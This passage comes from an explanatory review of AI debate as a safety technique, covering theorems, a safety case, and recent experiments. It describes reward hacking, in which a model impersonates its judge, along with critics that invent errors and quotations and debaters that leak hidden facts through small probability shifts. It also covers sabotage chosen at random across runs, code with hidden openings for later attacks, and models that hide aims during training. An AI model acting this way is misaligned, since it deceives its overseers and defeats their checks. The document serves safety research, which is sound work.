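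In ordinary online learning, the learner receives the correct answer after each question, except for k times when it receives a wrong one. If the learner could be forced to make at most L mistakes without these wrong answers, it could be forced to make about k + √(kL) + L with them, ignoring constants. The table compares this number with dk for d = L = 10.

| Wrong verdicts or answers (k) | Learning from debate | Ordinary online learning |
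|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 82 |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 5,234 |

As the number of errors grows, the ordinary learner makes only slightly more than one mistake for each wrong answer it receives, while the debaters still make about ten for each wrong verdict.

The judges' errors in the proof come at the worst possible times, and other sets of judges may be much easier to learn from. But a judge who repeatedly rejects the one argument that should decide the question is a fairly realistic example of systematic error. People often dismiss a correct argument because it's unfamiliar.

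Lechner and her co-authors also prove that the damage is at most on the order of dk when the debaters cooperate. Their method runs 4k copies of a learner and uses the majority's answer, but gives each verdict to only one copy, chosen at random. With k = 50, the wrong verdicts can mislead at most 50 of the 200 copies. The proof limits the expected number of mistakes to 16dk, or 8,000 in this case, so the constants can matter a lot. The model allows only yes-or-no verdicts, so the result leaves open whether a protocol that can report uncertainty, as Irving and his colleagues want, would do better.

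### A person who checks imperfectly

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who questions a single AI system and may make mistakes when checking its answers. The person accepts the system's claim after it passes enough checks and rejects it as soon as it fails one.

Suppose a correctly performed check exposes a false claim at least half the time. Five checks would then let a false claim through at most about 3.1 per cent of the time, below a target of 5 per cent. If the person performs each check correctly only 90 per cent of the time, each check's chance of exposing a false claim may fall to 45 per cent. Five checks could then let through up to 5.03 per cent of false claims, so the person needs a sixth check to meet the target.

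But each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. The person will perform all six checks correctly only about 53 per cent of the time, so the theorem guarantees a true claim only that chance of acceptance, even if the AI system always answers well. If each check is 99 per cent reliable, five are enough, and the guarantee rises to 95 per cent. More checks can't make up for unreliable checking, because they lead the person to reject more true claims as well as more false ones.

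Dividing a large check into small ones can help if people are much more reliable on the small ones. In one example, a person has to check the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Zhang and his co-authors assume that the person would multiply the matrices correctly about 94 per cent of the time, so checking this way could let through 6 per cent of wrong products. Five small random checks with the same total effort reduce this to 3 per cent, and still pass a correct product at least 91 per cent of the time. But if direct multiplication is only half as demanding as they assume, it also meets both of these limits.

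Small checks are less useful when each covers very little. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and the person checks one at random each time, reaching the 5 per cent target with 90 per cent reliability would take more than 300 passed checks. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss a broken requirement at most 1 per cent of the time.

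These figures for human reliability are assumptions and would be difficult to measure. The theorem needs a minimum reliability that holds whatever the AI system answers, including accurate answers presented in a way that makes mistakes more likely. An average success rate from ordinary use wouldn't establish that minimum, since a deceptive system could look for the presentation that confuses people most.

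### Honest arguments with another purpose

Even if training finds the honest strategy and the judge makes no mistakes, a debater may still have many honest ways to win, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, Alice could prove that it is by using the evidence that most suggests neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict on the bridge but also forms an impression of who is to blame, which nobody debated.

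They analyse a version of this in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice states the probability of a yes at each step. To reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact through the record, she can raise every probability slightly if the fact is true and lower every one slightly if it's false. If the shifts are small, Bob has no grounds to challenge her, and her chance of winning hardly changes. But over many steps, the answers contain more or fewer yeses than they should, and a reader who knows what to look for can recover the fact.

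The amount of information Alice can leak by shifting probabilities grows with the square of the shift times the number of steps. K measures how sensitive the protocol's result is to small shifts. If K equals 1, Alice can safely shift each probability by just under 1 in 2,400, so she would need roughly 6 million steps to leak one yes-or-no fact. A debater that writes ordinary prose has much more freedom, since it can choose its examples, their order and its emphasis.

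Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob challenge the average shift over many recent steps. With a window of 10,000 steps, he can catch a constant shift of 1 in 15,000, although the judge must do more work to check it. This protects only against shifts in a constant direction. Alice could keep the average shift close to zero by alternating between raising and lowering the probabilities, and still reveal the fact by her choice of which to do first.

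UK AISI has a related concern about tasks such as writing code, where the number of acceptable programs grows exponentially with their length. A system could therefore choose a program that works perfectly but leaves an opening for a later attack. A judge who checks only whether the program does its job would have no reason to reject it. The team wants an algorithm that makes a system choose at random among good solutions, so that the choice can't serve a hidden purpose, but has not yet formally defined what the algorithm should do.

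## How proofs direct experiments and experiments correct proofs

A theorem about debate can't by itself show that a particular AI system is safe, because it doesn't cover what training did to that system, how well people judge its arguments or how much damage it could do. Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case sketch partly to identify the most important missing evidence. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

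### Where the theorems enter a safety case

The table lists the sketch's four claims, what theorems about debate can contribute to each, and what else a developer would need.

| Claim | Support from theorems | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the system to play the debate game well | Debaters with limited computation can play close to an equilibrium | Signs that training has converged and that the system isn't withholding better arguments |
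| The game rewards correct answers | Debate gives nearly the same answers as a complete examination of the arguments | Evidence that a complete examination would reach the truth |
| Behaviour stays similar in deployment | None | A working process for continued training |
| Being right most of the time is enough | None | An analysis of how many bad actions serious harm would take |

Theorems are most useful for the second claim, but they support only half of it. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each one. A proof can show that debate reaches nearly the same answers as this process with far less work, but not that those answers are true.

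Buhl and colleagues give several reasons why the answers might be false. Some truths are hard to defend step by step, and a judge who sees only one subclaim can't notice that a word has changed meaning. The judge in training would also be a model that predicts what people would say, and it might predict badly or deliberately misrepresent them. Finally, the complete examination has to be stable, and they left a blank where the evidence for this should go.

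The first claim has a similar gap. A proof can show that good debaters exist, and scores that stop rising suggest that training has converged. But the developer also needs evidence that it converged on good debaters. The sketch treats exploration hacking as the main way this could go wrong, though it calls this view "mostly a hunch".

The fourth claim relies on arithmetic. Suppose sabotaging a research paper requires at least 20 bad actions, and the agent takes 50,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1 in 10,000. The agent then takes five bad actions per run on average, and if these occur independently, the chance of 20 or more in one run is about 1 in 3 million. But the agent could have the same average error rate if it took no bad actions in three quarters of its runs and 20 in each of the rest. It could choose which runs to sabotage at random, so resetting the data centre after each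 run, as the sketch proposes, wouldn't prevent the sabotage.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from safety-critical industries without following their practice. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers have tended to use it to justify a finished system. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which specifies the training method and working conditions before anyone builds the agent. The sketch also names three routes to harm (false research, malicious code and the agent's escape), but it analyzes only the first.

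### Testing a method meant for future systems

Developers can't yet run the system the safety case describes, so they have to test parts of the argument on current models. UK AISI lists three ways to do this.

One kind of experiment is sandwiching, in which a non-expert supervises a model and researchers compare the result with an expert's judgment or a known answer. It tests the whole supervision method at once, but only on tasks that somebody can already check.

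Researchers can also test a theorem's assumptions directly. For example, they can measure stability without a superhuman system, because it concerns how arguments respond to errors. But they may measure the wrong thing. Anyone who tested the faulty 2025 definition of stability before its correction could have got a reassuring result, even though the condition they tested didn't support the theorem.

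In the third approach, a red team deliberately trains misaligned models and other researchers try to correct them. This approach can miss any misbehaviour that the red team didn't think of or couldn't produce.

### Debates before a weaker judge

Most debate experiments are a form of sandwiching in which the judge is a person or a weaker AI model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a long text that only the debaters could see, and that it worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this setting. But when Kenton and colleagues tested debate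 without a hidden text that year, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

The early successes therefore don't match the theorems very well. A judge who can't see the text lacks information, and debaters can help by quoting it. In the theorems, the judge can see the whole question and lacks only the time or ability to work out the answer.

Carro and colleagues tested debate with 507 people, without hiding any text from them. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words to defend its assigned statement.

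Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs. But the debate group had more room to improve because it started with lower accuracy, and its members still answered more than 40 per cent of two-option questions wrong after the debate. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase in accuracy on those, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant.

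Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. When people judged in groups, a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. No method of combining AI judges produced a significant gain, even with more judges. This is a problem for the safety case, which depends on an AI judge responding to arguments as people do.

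*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when AI judges benefit from debate. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. A critic that was free to agree assessed the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

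In three of the five pairs of models tested, letting the judge hear the critic as well as the defence raised its score by 7 to 16 points. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. The other two pairs showed no benefit.

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between these groups. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had responded. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the second difference matters for the theorems because they assume that the judge makes the decisive check, and a language model may just repeat the critic's claims.

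Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. In the 2018 theory, each further exchange lets the judge settle harder problems. This experiment supports using critics but gives little evidence about longer debates.

### What training does to the debaters

These debaters weren't trained to win. Such training could make them better at finding the truth or at fooling the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which training a model by having it debate itself about a hidden text improved the judge's accuracy by about 4 per cent.

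Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a more demanding test at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's verdicts determine another's reward. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. They used the right answers only to measure the results.

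When the judge was given only Alice's solution, Alice learned to win without being right by adding text that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90 per cent of Alice's solutions contained such text by the time training was 30 per cent complete. Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

In the debate version, Bob criticised each solution, and his reward fell as Alice's rose. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without Bob and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded her directly for right answers. The two-point gain is modest. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is more useful because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

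The result depended on a word limit, which isn't in any of the theorems. Without it, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues limited him to 150 words, which may also have prevented him from explaining subtle errors. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier problems and found that accuracy rose, but the critic misled the judge with false objections.

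The researchers also tried a much weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. With this judge, Bob made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply improved both the judge's verdicts and her own accuracy. Rebuttals made no difference in Elasky's experiment, but those critics had no training that rewarded them for bluffing.

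Kenton and colleagues also provide some evidence for the first claim in the safety case. They matched each debater against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40 per cent of training, neither side was clearly improving, and the two didn't seem to be cycling through the same strategies. This suggests that training had settled, but not that it had found the best strategies.

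A separate experiment suggests that Bob could have done better. When the researchers rewarded him for judging solutions correctly, he became accurate. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly, probably because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. Bob's debate scores could therefore level off while he still had useful knowledge he hadn't learned to convey.

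The game also differs from the theorems in what counts as winning. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. Even if Bob pointed out such a step, the judge might have had to solve the problem to judge the answer. In most of the debate theorems, one false step is enough to decide the debate.

### Criticising the criticism

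DeepSeek trained a model on full mathematical proofs instead of final answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and score it 1 if complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors, and 0 if fundamentally wrong. The verifier received more reward the closer its scores were to those given by mathematicians.

This let the verifier earn full reward on a proof that deserved a 0 by inventing an error and giving the proof a 0. The team therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the alleged flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented flaw could earn nothing. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself supplied these ratings.

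The team then used the verifier to reward a model that writes proofs. Mathematicians who assessed its best work found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

As the proofs improved, the team needed scores for harder proofs. They had the verifier write many analyses of each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the alleged flaws, since checking a flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely, and its scores agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

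Li and colleagues call this training "debate-like", and it shows that criticism of criticism can work on a large scale. But the verifier is rewarded for matching a score, not for beating the model that writes the proofs, so the theorems about debate equilibria don't apply. The process also gives a proof full marks if none of the analyses finds a real flaw. Running the same verifier many times helps catch flaws it sometimes detects, but not flaws it always misses. A model that learned to write proofs with flaws the verifier always misses would get full marks for obfuscated arguments.

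### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to answer questions about long texts. A stronger model judged the final subclaims.

Training had little effect. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and in a sample debate his estimates were all close to 50 per cent even though he could read the text. Alice's subclaims were often barely relevant to the claim they were supposed to support.

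Guan and Hou's experiment can't show which strategies a well-trained Alice would learn, because Alice's behaviour hardly changed during training and the smallest version received only about 20 updates. Their results therefore don't establish their conclusion that the protocol's incentives don't match what models can learn from this kind of training, and that the failure isn't due to model size. They acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow and the rewards were noisy, and that they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

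They also changed the game by training Bob to make accurate estimates, whereas in the theorem he tries to minimise Alice's score. To represent stability, they checked each final subclaim several times and took a majority vote. This reduces random errors in the judgments, but doesn't show whether the main claim would still hold despite the remaining errors.

The table compares the experiments on three features of the later debate theorems.

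| Experiment | Training rewards winning the debate | Debate narrows to one subclaim | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | No | No | People or weaker models |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | No | Weaker models |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | No | Weaker model |
| Shao and colleagues | No | No | Models trained on expert scores |
| Guan and Hou | For Alice only | Yes | Stronger model |

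Only Guan and Hou had their debaters break a claim into smaller and smaller parts, which is how the theorems let a judge settle questions far too large to examine in full. The positive results all come from experiments without this step. They are good evidence that criticism can help a judge, but much weaker evidence about whether the theorems describe real debates.

### Models told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also ran a simple version of the third kind of test. They instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and in some runs they also instructed Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. At first Alice obeyed, and sometimes she clumsily mentioned her instructions in her solution. During training she learned to ignore the instructions, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debate. With the weaker judge, Bob kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him,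 but Alice still improved.

This shows that the reward for winning can overcome an instruction to lie. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild. Alice had no aim of her own that she might lose by giving correct answers. A model with a hidden aim might answer correctly during training to protect that aim and act on it later, and its training scores would look the same as those of a model without one.

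In Zhang and colleagues' method, a person questions a single AI system. In a related test, they replaced the person with a second model and instructed the first to defend wrong answers to very difficult questions. The second model rejected most of these answers. But their theorem depends on how often a person makes mistakes when checking, which a test without people can't measure.

### Turning stability into a measurement

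In 2025, UK AISI listed two questions for experimenters: whether stability is a problem in practice, and whether obfuscated arguments appear in debates between AI systems. The experiments above don't answer either question, but researchers could already investigate the first using real arguments and current models and judges.

A researcher might collect 400 arguments about the results of AI research. Each would consist of a conclusion, a set of subclaims and a rule for combining the subclaims, such as a majority vote. Careful judges would decide whether each subclaim was true. The researcher would then reverse a few of their judgments, show the altered set to new judges and count how often the new judges reached a different conclusion.

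An argument's ρ gives a limit to compare this count against. If ρ is 4 and each judgment has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion should change at most 8 per cent of the time.

The simplest method is to reverse each judgment independently with a 2 per cent chance, but this can be badly misleading. The table shows how often the conclusion would change under independent errors, and under the most harmful pattern of errors with the same 2 per cent chance for each judgment.

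| Argument | ρ | Independent errors | Most harmful pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority | 3.9 | Almost never | 8 per cent |
| A proof has 20 steps and needs all of them | 20 | 33 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 50 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority | 50 | 35 per cent | 100 per cent |

If errors are independent, the first argument looks perfectly reliable, because 17 of the supporting papers would have to be wrong at once. But the theorem also allows for errors that papers share, so the experiment has to include them. The researcher could reverse judgments in groups that share a dataset, method or source, and have an AI model search for the most damaging groups.

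She would also need to know how often errors occur together. The Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, lists this as an open problem, because an AI system could offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source. Experts could investigate this by rechecking the original judgments. If 2 per cent are wrong and the errors are independent, both judgments in a pair will be wrong about once in 2,500 pairs. If experts instead find both wrong once in 100 pairs from the same source, the errors are strongly correlated.

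Judges might ignore the argument and keep the same conclusion whatever happens to the subclaims, which would look like perfect stability. The experiment therefore also needs a control, in which the researcher reverses most of the subclaims in some arguments and checks that the conclusion changes.

The results would support the guarantee if conclusions changed no more often than ρ predicts, even when errors came in groups, and if the new judges followed the agreed rule. Some of the arguments should come from models trained to win debates, since their arguments may be less stable than those people write.

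If a reversal at one step often overturned the conclusion, that would count against the guarantee. A reversal is most likely to do this at an early step that all the others depend on. The Alignment Project points out that the theorems for prover-estimator debate assume everyone knows which steps are unstable, and calls this assumption unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

A high error rate among the judges would also weaken the theorem's guarantee. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of the same step varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. If ρ is 4 and judges are wrong about a quarter of the subclaims, the theorem allows the conclusion to be wrong every time.

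The protocol determines how much the researcher could conclude from 400 arguments. The theorem about training with prover-estimator debate requires unstable questions to be extremely rare, at most 1 in 25,600 in the earlier example with ρ equal to 4 and three levels. To be 95 per cent confident that this condition holds, she would have to test about 77,000 arguments without finding an unstable one. Testing 400 could show that the condition fails, but would be too few to confirm it.

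The newer protocol by Li and colleagues is easier to assess because Bob can reject any argument that is too sensitive to errors. Unstable arguments therefore make the protocol less useful but don't help a liar win. If 300 of the 400 arguments were stable enough, the researcher could estimate that debate would be usable on about 75 per cent of similar questions, give or take four points.

These estimates apply only to the models and judges she tested. She could learn more about future systems by repeating the experiment with several generations of debaters. If ρ stayed near 4 as the models improved, she would have some reason to expect a similar value for the next generation. If ρ doubled with each generation, a three-level debate would need about eight times as many human judgments each time, and developers could estimate when it would stop being affordable.
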